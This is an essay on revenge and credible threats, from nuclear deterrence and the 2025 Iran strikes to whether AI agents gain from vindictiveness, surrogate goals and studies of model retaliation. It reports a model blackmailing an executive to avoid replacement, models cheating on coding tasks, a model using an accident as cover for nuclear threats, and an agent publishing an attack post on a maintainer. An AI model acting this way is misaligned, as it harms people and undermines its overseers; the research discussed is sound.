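Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argued in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017) that human psychology makes threats of retaliation credible. People want revenge even when it gains them nothing, and they know that others do too. A leader considering a first strike therefore expects the survivors to retaliate, whether or not retaliation would do them any good.

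The expectation need not be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 1 if the victim did nothing and lose 100 if the victim fired back. With a probability p of revenge, the attack pays only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 100

which means p must be below 1/101, or about 1%. In Friedman and Singh's trust game, by comparison, a partner kept his word only if at least a quarter of trusters were vengeful. Nuclear revenge is so destructive that a small chance of it should be enough to deter anyone who thinks at all about the consequences. Nobody needs to be sure that the survivors would be furious, as long as nobody can be sure that they would be calm.

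Bluffing about nuclear retaliation is unusually easy. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister could secretly forbid retaliation and the country would be just as safe. In the earlier trust game, players who only pretended to be vengeful eventually ruined the protection for everyone, because partners tested them. Testing a nuclear power is too dangerous, so its enemies never find out whether it is bluffing.

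The argument has weaknesses. Most of the evidence that people take pointless revenge comes from laboratory experiments, in which victims lose a few dollars and punish the person who cheated them. A submarine commander who retaliated for a nuclear attack would mainly kill civilians who had no say in it. Feuding families have accepted such collective punishment, but many people would recoil from it, and nobody knows how a particular commander would behave. No nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons, which is consistent with the theory, but leaders may not have wanted to.

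Vengefulness is also dangerous when the original offence never happened. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In the trust game, a vengeful person loses only a little payoff when she avenges an accident, but a government that retaliated for this false alarm would have started the war it was trying to prevent. The people who handle the warnings therefore need to be slow to anger, while potential attackers need to believe that someone higher in the chain of command is quick to anger.

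### Retaliation for show

Few leaders want to fight to the end over honor, and some have found ways to retaliate without doing much harm. On 22 June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving advance warning. Iran's security council said Iran had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs.

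Nobody died in Iran's missile attack on the base. President Donald Trump said that defenders had shot down 13 of 14 missiles and ignored the other because it was not a threat, though the Pentagon later confirmed that one had hit the base. He called the attack "very weak" and thanked Iran for the early notice. Within hours he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

Firing as many missiles as the other side dropped bombs follows the form of "an eye for an eye" but ignores the damage. It works because face depends on what everyone can see. Iran's government could show its own people that it had struck an American base, and Trump could tell his that the attack had failed. Disagreement over damage keeps feuds going, but here it helped to end the exchange, because each government could give the account that suited it. The United States had lost so little that it could let the exchange end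 with Iran's reply.

Iran had done something similar in January 2020, after an American drone killed its general Qassem Soleimani. It warned the Iraqi government before firing ballistic missiles at Iraqi bases housing American troops. The missiles killed no one, but more than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries. Had the missiles landed slightly differently, they could have killed soldiers whose deaths Washington would have felt obliged to avenge. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew on alert for an American response shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake, killing all 176 people on board.

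Harmless retaliation also weakens deterrence. It saves face with people who judge by appearances, but the enemy's generals know how little damage it did. The ceasefire of June 2025 left the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme unsettled, and a government that expects a warning before the missiles arrive has less to fear from attacking again.

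## Would AI agents gain from being vindictive?

Vengefulness protects a person only if others can see it, it is hard to fake, and it lasts even after that person learns that revenge doesn't benefit them. Nuclear war is an exception, because nobody dares to test a threat. AI agents, programs that act for a person or a company, may differ from people on all three points, because they may be able to rewrite their own code and other agents may be able to read it.

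### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how programs can make promises and threats that hold even if they meet only once. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two self-interested people who play once will both defect.

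Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that chooses for him and can read the other player's program. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

He proved that the same method works in other games. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure if all the others tried to minimize his payoff, because they are written to minimize the payoff of anyone who submits a different program.

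An AI agent can make a threat of revenge credible with a line of code, without the temper a person would need. In Friedman and Singh's trust game, an agent could carry an instruction to inflict 1.2 units of harm on anyone who betrays it. A partner who read the instruction would keep his word, just as he would with a person whose taste for revenge, v, was 0.6.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it defects against a copy that differs by a single space. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust one, which simulates what the other program would do against it and then does the same. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation.

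*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used mathematical proof instead. A later program of this kind, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof if the search can run long enough, even though each has to prove that the other cooperates before it cooperates itself.

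Agents built on language models are much harder to read than these short programs. A rival may only be able to send them questions, or may know only which company made them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) modelled this by giving each program a set of probabilities about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the more the programs could tell about each other, the more they cooperated. With no information, they were playing the ordinary game, where everyone defects.

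### Where a mimic could still hide

In the trust game, a player who pretends to be vindictive does well only while partners can't tell that he is bluffing. A partner who can read an AI agent's code would detect the bluff, because the code would contain no instruction to retaliate.

But partners have to know that the code they read is the code that will run. Tennenholtz assumes that one computer receives both programs and runs them, so neither player can swap his program afterwards. Two companies whose agents negotiate online have no such computer. Under the Agent2Agent Protocol, a new standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* notes that the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do.

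Partners also have to understand the code they read. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, each program could read its opponent's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a newer approach, in which a language model reads the opponent's code and predicts what it is likely to do. That should work on a wider range of programs than formal proof, but the prediction can be wrong, and a mimic could write its code to mislead the model.

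### Deleting the threat after the offence

Suppose a partner betrays the agent that carries the instruction to inflict 1.2 units of harm, and the agent would lose 0.6 by carrying it out. The agent ends up with −1.6 if it follows the instruction and −1 if it deletes it. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and can rewrite itself will delete it. A partner who foresees this expects to keep 2 by betraying the agent, instead of 0.8, so the instruction doesn't deter him. The agent is like the sensible farmer, who drops his lawsuit when he sees what it will cost.

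Here a vindictive preference has an advantage over a rule. An agent that wants betrayers to suffer does not want to remove that desire, because it would then let them off. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) argue more generally that preferences are "stickier" than other parts of an agent's behaviour, because agents will usually try to preserve them.

The agent's owner bears the losses from its revenge, though, and may not want it. The owner could switch the agent off or restore an earlier version, so a rival would have to judge how vindictive the owner is as well as the agent.

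An agent could also give up the power to change its mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of an AI that deploys another agent bound to instructions that outsiders can check. If nobody can alter those instructions, the threat to retaliate is credible even without a vindictive preference, but nobody can call off the retaliation if the supposed offence was an accident.

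### Two agents and one prize

Suppose two agents have to divide 10. Each can lock in a demand for 8, backed by a device that destroys everything if the other refuses. If neither locks in, they take 5 each. If only one locks in, the other accepts 2, because refusing would leave it with nothing. If both do, their demands add up to 16, neither can give way, and both get 0.

| | Other agent does not lock in | Other agent locks in |
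|---|---|---|
| **Agent does not lock in** | 5 | 2 |
| **Agent locks in** | 8 | 0 |

An even split can't last, because an agent that expects the other to hold back gets 8 by locking in, rather than 5. If one agent is sure to lock in, the other does best to give way, but two identical agents have no way to settle which one gives way. In the remaining equilibrium, each locks in with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between locking in and holding back. Locking in brings 8(1 − p) on average and holding back brings 5(1 − p) + 2p, which are equal when p is 60%. Both agents then lock in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and get nothing. Each expects 3.2 on average, compared with 5 if neither could make threats.

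The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of something, and discover only afterwards that the other has done the same. The demands can't both be met, and the result is bad because both commitments are perfectly credible. Being able to inspect each other doesn't help if the AIs commit at the same time.

An agent could try to avoid this by making its demand for 8 lapse if the other agent has locked in too. But a rival that learned of the lapse clause could safely lock in 8 itself, so each agent has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

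Agents can do better with Tennenholtz's programs. If both hand in a program that splits the 10 evenly with an exact copy and locks in 8 against anything else, each gets 5, and an agent that hands in anything else gets at most 2. However, another program could just as well give one agent 8 and the other 2. If each agent hands in the program that favours itself, the programs don't match, so both lock in and destroy everything. To avoid this, the agents must agree in advance on what is fair.

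### Which preferences would last?

If developers copy the most successful agents, preferences could spread among AI agents much as they do in evolutionary models. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) examines this for spite and altruism. Its model covers the earlier example of two competing firms, which each make 4 units and earn 16 if both maximize profit.

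Suppose one boss is spiteful and counts every dollar her rival earns as a loss of a third of a dollar. If he knows this, he expects her to produce more, so he produces less. She produces 4.8 units and earns 17.3, while he produces 3.6 and earns 13.0, so spite spreads. Once both bosses are spiteful, each produces 4.5 units and earns only 13.5. Earlier models ended their analysis at this point and predicted that exactly this much spite would last.

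DiGiovanni and colleagues added players who ignore their rival's preferences. Against a firm that always makes 4 units, the spiteful boss makes about 4.7 and earns 15.6, less than she would earn without spite. The other firm earns 13.3, more than the 13.0 it would earn by making less. Once these players are included, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out the best response to a rival also lowers a player's payoff, even slightly, the only stable player is the one that always makes 4 units and ignores its rival.

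When agents play many games, the advantage can shift back to players with a general preference, who can work out all their actions from it, while a stubborn player needs a separate fixed action for each game. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that a preference won if the penalty for storing each extra action was large enough. Players became spiteful if their actions mostly harmed each other and altruistic if they mostly helped. They became spiteful even when a strongly harmful game made up only about a tenth of play and the other game was mildly helpful.

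To get these results, they had to penalise each stored action 100 to 200 times as heavily as the reasoning, which they admit might look unrealistic. They also assumed that everyone's preferences are known. They suggest that AI agents trained together might acquire spiteful preferences, because training tends to favour simple solutions. But the spite in their model needs no provocation, unlike vengefulness, which they didn't test and which might do better or worse against stubborn players.

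*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* examines an agent that can only cooperate, the opposite of a vindictive one. In its model, people play a prisoner's dilemma with strangers through AI agents. Each person picks either the cooperate-only agent or an unrestricted one, and the other player can see which. Some people are selfish, and the rest get extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate.

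With the payoffs used above and an extra satisfaction of 3, these cooperators would cooperate without AI only if they made up at least half the population. Suppose they make up 40% and AI agents become available. By the model's formulas, 70% of them choose the restricted agent, and the other cooperators cooperate with it. Selfish people can also see the restriction, but they defect. Selfish people average 2.12, compared with 1.31 for cooperators, so they become more common. This continues until cooperators make up only a sixth of the population and nobody uses the restricted agent.

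The restricted agent fails because it promises good behaviour to everyone, including people who cheat it. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is unrestricted, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, picks the restricted agent and gets a payoff of 3. But there are other equilibria in which selfish people still do better. Refusal is a mild punishment that needs no anger, and Tennenholtz's program does something similar when it defects against anything but a copy of itself.

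### Would rivals notice a milder agent?

If vengefulness deters rivals, developers who make their agents milder might expose them to worse deals. Macé and colleagues think this danger is small. They count vengefulness as a kind of spite, which they define as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions, and they expect rivals to react little to how spiteful an AI is, either because the rivals can't tell or because they made their own commitments earlier.

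Suppose, in the division of 10, that a vengeful agent would let everything be destroyed rather than give 8 to a rival who has locked in that demand, while a mild agent would accept the remaining 2. A rival who learns of the vengeful agent's temper before committing itself gains nothing by locking in, so they split the 10 evenly. Assume that a rival who doesn't learn of it locks in, which leaves both with nothing. If the chance that the rival learns in time is r, the vengeful agent gets 5r on average, so it does better than the mild one only if r is above 40%.

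Some evidence suggests that r is low. Observers who judged strangers' tempers from photographs did little better than guessing, and Southern presidents got into about as many disputes as others. The winners of the 2013 tournament did well without reading their opponents. A threat may also come too early for the target's temper to matter. In an online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research plans, one participant considers an agent whose policy is never to give in. Knowingly threatening such an agent would be irrational, but a rival might have committed itself to the threat when it expected a different policy.

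On the other hand, AI agents may be easier to predict than people. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a rival could provoke one copy thousands of times in private and learn how another will react. Rivals can also form a view of AI agents in general. If one developer quietly made its agents milder, perhaps nobody would notice. But if every developer did, rivals would learn that it had become safer to threaten AI agents, just as partners in the trust game stop keeping their word once vengeful people become too rare. The argument that rivals won't react is therefore stronger for a single developer than for the whole industry.

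If rivals don't react to an AI agent's vindictiveness, it only brings losses. If they react because they can read the agent's code and trust that it won't change, a plain rule to retaliate deters them just as well. A vindictive preference has an advantage only when rivals can learn how the agent behaves but can't check its rules, or when the agent could delete a rule but wouldn't want to delete a desire for revenge.

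Macé and colleagues add that reducing spite matters most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, because people then have little reason to mind if the AI gets worse deals and good reason to want it to avoid destructive conflict. They think reducing spite is only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

### Threats against harmless targets

Another approach leaves the threats in place but makes carrying them out harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

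Suppose Bob had built his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob loses nothing. Researchers call this concern about burnt money a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

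Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes can reduce the damage from conflict without shifting bargaining power, and that, unlike Tennenholtz's programs, they don't require agents to agree on what is fair.

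Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money, so credibility is still a problem. She also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to yield to the harmful threat, but if she ignored the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats without gaining anything.

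Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether models gave in to both equally often. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a threat involved burning money, then translated any that did into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. Training a model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects.

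Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as much as to real ones, and had to be instructed not to. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were several generations old by the time the paper appeared, so newer ones may behave differently. An agent that yields to harmless threats is easy to exploit, which would be a bigger problem for its owner than the agent's lack of vindictiveness.

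The same idea could apply to revenge. Harmless retaliation, like Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, normally weakens deterrence. But if an offender's agent had a surrogate goal, it would fear harmless retaliation as much as harmful retaliation, so the avenger could retaliate without hurting anyone.

The agenda describes one version of this arrangement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demand. In the division of 10, giving in means taking 2, so each agent would keep at least 2 when both lock in their demands.

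| | Chance that each agent locks in | Chance that both do | What each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash destroys everything | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| Each keeps 2 after a clash, and demands stay the same | 60% | 36% | 3.92 |
| Each keeps 2 after a clash, and demands adjust | 100% | 100% | 2 |

If the agents lock in their demands as often as before, each gains 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. But once a clash leaves each of them with 2, locking in never leaves an agent worse off. If both then lock in every time, each gets 2, which is less than the 3.2 they expected when a clash destroyed everything. Insurers face a similar problem when people with fire insurance become careless with matches.

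The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept a way of making conflict less destructive only if the other side won't demand more as a result. A renegotiation program can meet this condition because it makes the same demand whether or not the other agent uses one, and looks for an outcome both prefer to destruction only after a clash. A surrogate goal can also work if the agent that sets the demands already fears a harmless threat as much as a real one. The Center therefore thinks agents may have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other commitments.

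A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AIs left no humans alive to give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, and later conflicts would be as destructive as the first. The Center suggests that developers write an exception for that case.

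## Do today's AI systems retaliate, and would they escalate?

An AI agent could become vindictive without its developer intending it, because a language model learns from what people have written and from whatever earns it a high score in training. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

1. Vengefulness might pay as a commitment. If agents train against one another, an agent that others expect to fight at a loss may get better deals, so training would favour it.
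2. Harming rivals might raise an agent's score directly. If developers keep whichever agent ranks first, it gains by dragging the others down.
3. The agent might imitate people, who often retaliate when it brings them no benefit.
4. The agent might learn a sensible habit of punishing and then apply it too widely or too harshly.

The first is Frank's argument applied to training. The fourth could happen because training only corrects behaviour that occurs. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, and each would defect forever if the other defected once. Neither ever defects, so both score 3 a round. Agents that would punish one defection and then forgive it also score 3, so training doesn't favour them over the harsher agents.

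The difference appears once the agents make mistakes. If each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a pair has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of getting through 100 rounds without an accident. After the first accident, the forgiving pair soon recovers, while the harsh pair falls permanently to 1 point a round.

Macé and colleagues add that a general desire to punish may be simpler to learn than working out which punishments are worthwhile. They suggest that developers score agents on their own results instead of their rank, and filter vengeful behaviour out of training data. But developers will sometimes want agents to punish cheats, so they need a way to tell useful punishment from spite. Macé and colleagues did not test these arguments on a model.

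### What happens when a model gets too angry

There is some evidence that models absorb human patterns of anger. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a distinctive pattern of activity inside the model for each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changed. Their paper, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), stresses that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

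In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model, which Anthropic never released, used blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios like this one. Moderately strengthening the anger pattern raised that rate. But when the researchers strengthened it much more, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

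A blackmailer's threat works only while he can still choose not to carry it out. Moderate anger made the model more likely to threaten, but strong anger made it do the harm at once, without a threat, which gave the executive no reason to cooperate. Hirshleifer similarly argued that people's anger deters if it depends on what the other person does next.

The researchers set the level of anger themselves, so the test does not show that a model would become this angry unprompted. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail.

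Anthropic's other results suggest that a model's anger would make a poor commitment device. The emotion patterns mostly reflect the passage the model is reading or writing, not a lasting mood, so a grudge would have to be kept in the agent's notes or its record of the conversation. Strengthening the pattern for desperation also made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. If anger can work the same way, other agents might not notice it, in which case it would not deter them.

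### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him, accused him of gatekeeping, and told him that his "prejudice is hurting matplotlib".

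In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. In a 2026 post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison reports that the agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts and switched between models from different companies. He said he had not ordered the post or read it before it was published, and he apologised to Shambaugh. Shambaugh pointed out in a follow-up post, copied on Longterm Wiki, that the operator did not explain why he left the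 agent running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 5% chance that a human was posing as the AI. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he says that the file describing the agent's personality was probably "primed for drama" and that the agent then wrote the attack on its own. Willison finds this plausible, but notes that a person could easily instruct an agent to do the same thing.

If Shambaugh is right, the agent retaliated, but its post also made a demand. The attack was therefore closer to the angry bargaining that Sell and colleagues describe than to revenge for its own sake. This is a single case, and nobody has shown that the attack made other maintainers more willing to accept code from agents.

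The case also shows how little effort an agent needs to retaliate. In Friedman and Singh's model, a person with a taste for revenge v inflicts v/c units of harm, where c is how much the person gives up to inflict each unit. With v = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the person inflicts 0.2 units. If researching and publishing an attack takes almost no effort, so that c is 0.01, the same taste for revenge leads to 10 units. Such an agent's threats would be easy to believe, but it would lack the restraint that this sacrifice imposes on people.

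### Forgiving a betrayal

Researchers have more control in repeated games. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and simple programs, and the language models made almost 32,000 decisions. In one tournament, which included models from three companies, each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The table shows how often each model cooperated, depending on what happened in the previous round.

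| Model | After the other player exploited it | After it exploited the other player | After both defected | Average rounds for two copies to recover from one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |

The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that two copies of a model start from a single defection, choose independently and respond only to the previous round. Two Claude copies would soon cooperate again, but two Gemini copies would usually still be defecting when the match ended, since matches lasted about nine rounds on average.

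Gemini's harshness helped it in this tournament, where programs that scored well became more numerous. It grew from four copies to six. Claude, which was forgiving, still grew from four to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. All three models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Refusing to cooperate with a cheat is also weak evidence of vengefulness, because it protects the player's own score. Games in which players must pay to punish give better evidence, but their results conflict. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that models enforcing fairness give more weight to emotion than to cost. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no retaliation in a game where players contributed to a common fund and could fine each other. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged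 from −0.13 to 0.12. Students often retaliated in Fehl and colleagues' similar game.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up the games. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends changing the wording, the characters and the format of the agents' memory to check that a result still holds.

### Simulated nuclear crises

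Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studied how models behave when they can threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats seldom worked. After an action at the nuclear level, from a nuclear alert upwards, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Threats worked mainly when the threatener had already shown that it would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though the models sometimes reduced the violence.

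GPT-5.2 escalated much further when its games had a deadline. It lost all four games without one, as its rivals learned that it would hold back, but won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Some students in Fehl's experiment similarly saved their punishment for the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

The games may exaggerate how aggressive the models are. A model that conceded would probably lose, no real people would die if it fought on, and some scenarios included a warning that its opportunity might never return. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. However, Payne cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States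 and China.

A model can also escalate without being angry or vengeful. Payne's models mostly justified their attacks by the territory or credibility they stood to lose. Such calculations can still produce the same exchange of attacks as a feud.

### Would AI agents misjudge the harm they do?

People tend to see the harm they cause as smaller than their victims do. The clearest test for this magnitude gap in a model would be to have it judge the same act once as perpetrator and once as victim. None of these studies did so, but some of the models' explanations resemble a perpetrator's account. GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Mistral Large 3 justified coercive actions by citing laws and norms.

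Software agents lack the brain mechanism that made people press too hard in the finger experiment, and they could compare exact records of what each side lost. But their owners may disagree about what a loss is worth, and an agent that has data only on its owner's losses will tend to favor its owner.

Speed would make any remaining bias more dangerous. If each reply is 1.4 times as hard as the last, as in the earlier calculation, the twentieth is more than 800 times as hard as the first blow. AI agents that reply once a minute would get that far in 20 minutes, while people who reply once a week would take about five months, which leaves time for relatives or courts to intervene.

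### Accidents and mistaken blame

There is better evidence that accidents can draw models into an escalating spiral. In Payne's simulation, the computer occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the change. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident raised it to that level.

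Contrition can stop a feud, but the models that caused an accident did not always try to put it right. In one case, Claude reasoned that its rival didn't know the escalation was accidental, so Claude could use the accident as cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

Models seem able to allow for noise. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a player that moved at random, Gemini cooperated after being exploited 11% of the time, up from 3%, and GPT-4o mini did so 23% of the time, up from 16%. But in *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), models playing aggressive children responded more aggressively to provocation and ambiguous harm than to neutral situations. Because they were following instructions, this shows only that a model can reproduce the human habit of assuming the worst.

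Running many copies of a model changes the risk of mistaken retaliation. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a harmless message for an attack on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. That would mean more days without mistakes, but when mistakes did happen, hundreds of agents might retaliate at once.

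### Would they blame the whole group?

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests with three Claude models. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, shared points for ten rounds. In one scenario, a member of an agent's own group was then caught cheating in a tournament. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agents stopped giving the cheat any points but treated the rest of the group almost as before, unlike feuding families who avenged a murder by killing the murderer's brother.

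The agents were less careful when the group seemed to approve. In another scenario, two members of an agent's own group persecuted it while the others went along. With 12 of the 15 models, agents then stopped giving much to those others and mostly kept the points themselves. Agents also judged strangers by the names of the strangers' groups. When an individual's record contradicted the group's, the 11 stronger models relied on the individual's record, while the four smallest relied on the group's.

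Fourteen rounds after the persecutors apologised or returned the points, the stronger models still gave them almost nothing. A public reprimand of the persecutors by the group's other members did the most to restore victims' attachment to the group. The models' refusal to share is harsher than most of the human forgiveness studies would suggest, but an agent loses nothing by refusing, so the refusal may be caution rather than revenge.

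Blaming a group makes more sense when its members are copies of one model. The brothers of Ellison Hatfield's killers had their own temperaments, but if one copy of an agent cheats, the other copies probably would too. Avoiding all the copies may therefore be sensible, but punishing them all would harm owners who had done nothing wrong.

Evidence from larger populations of agents is mixed on whether quarrels spread. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 148,000 agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. Agents tended to withdraw from hostile exchanges, but early conflict in a discussion made later conflict more likely. Few conversations went beyond a single reply, so there was little opportunity for a feud.

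*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days. In four of them, all the agents used the same model, with each town using a different company's model, and the fifth town mixed the models. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents retaliated against each other in chains of punching, intimidation and theft. Claude agents broke no rules in their own town, but one retaliated in the mixed town. How a model behaves among its own copies may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat others.

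### Would they fight to save face?

Payne's models often reasoned like leaders who feared humiliation. In one game between two copies of Claude, one recognised that the crisis was spiralling but escalated sharply anyway, because backing down would show rivals everywhere that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This resembles the logic of an honor culture, but Payne had cast the models as national leaders, and they may have been repeating what such leaders usually say.

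He also suggests that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. The two Claude copies believed each other's threats, and their game reached nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also rated each other as highly credible played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model's own inclinations seem to matter more than its beliefs about its opponent, though it is hard to say more with only one game per pair.

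A model with millions of copies has more reputation at stake than any single person, because if one copy gives way in public, rivals may learn to press all the others. Its developer therefore has a reason to make its agents retaliate, even if they feel nothing like anger, much as Schelling's insurance company fights small claims to protect itself in later ones.

With one update, a developer can also make all copies of its model less likely to retaliate, whereas no clan elder could change all his young men at once. But the update would reach only that developer's models. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so no single developer could have been sure of stopping it.
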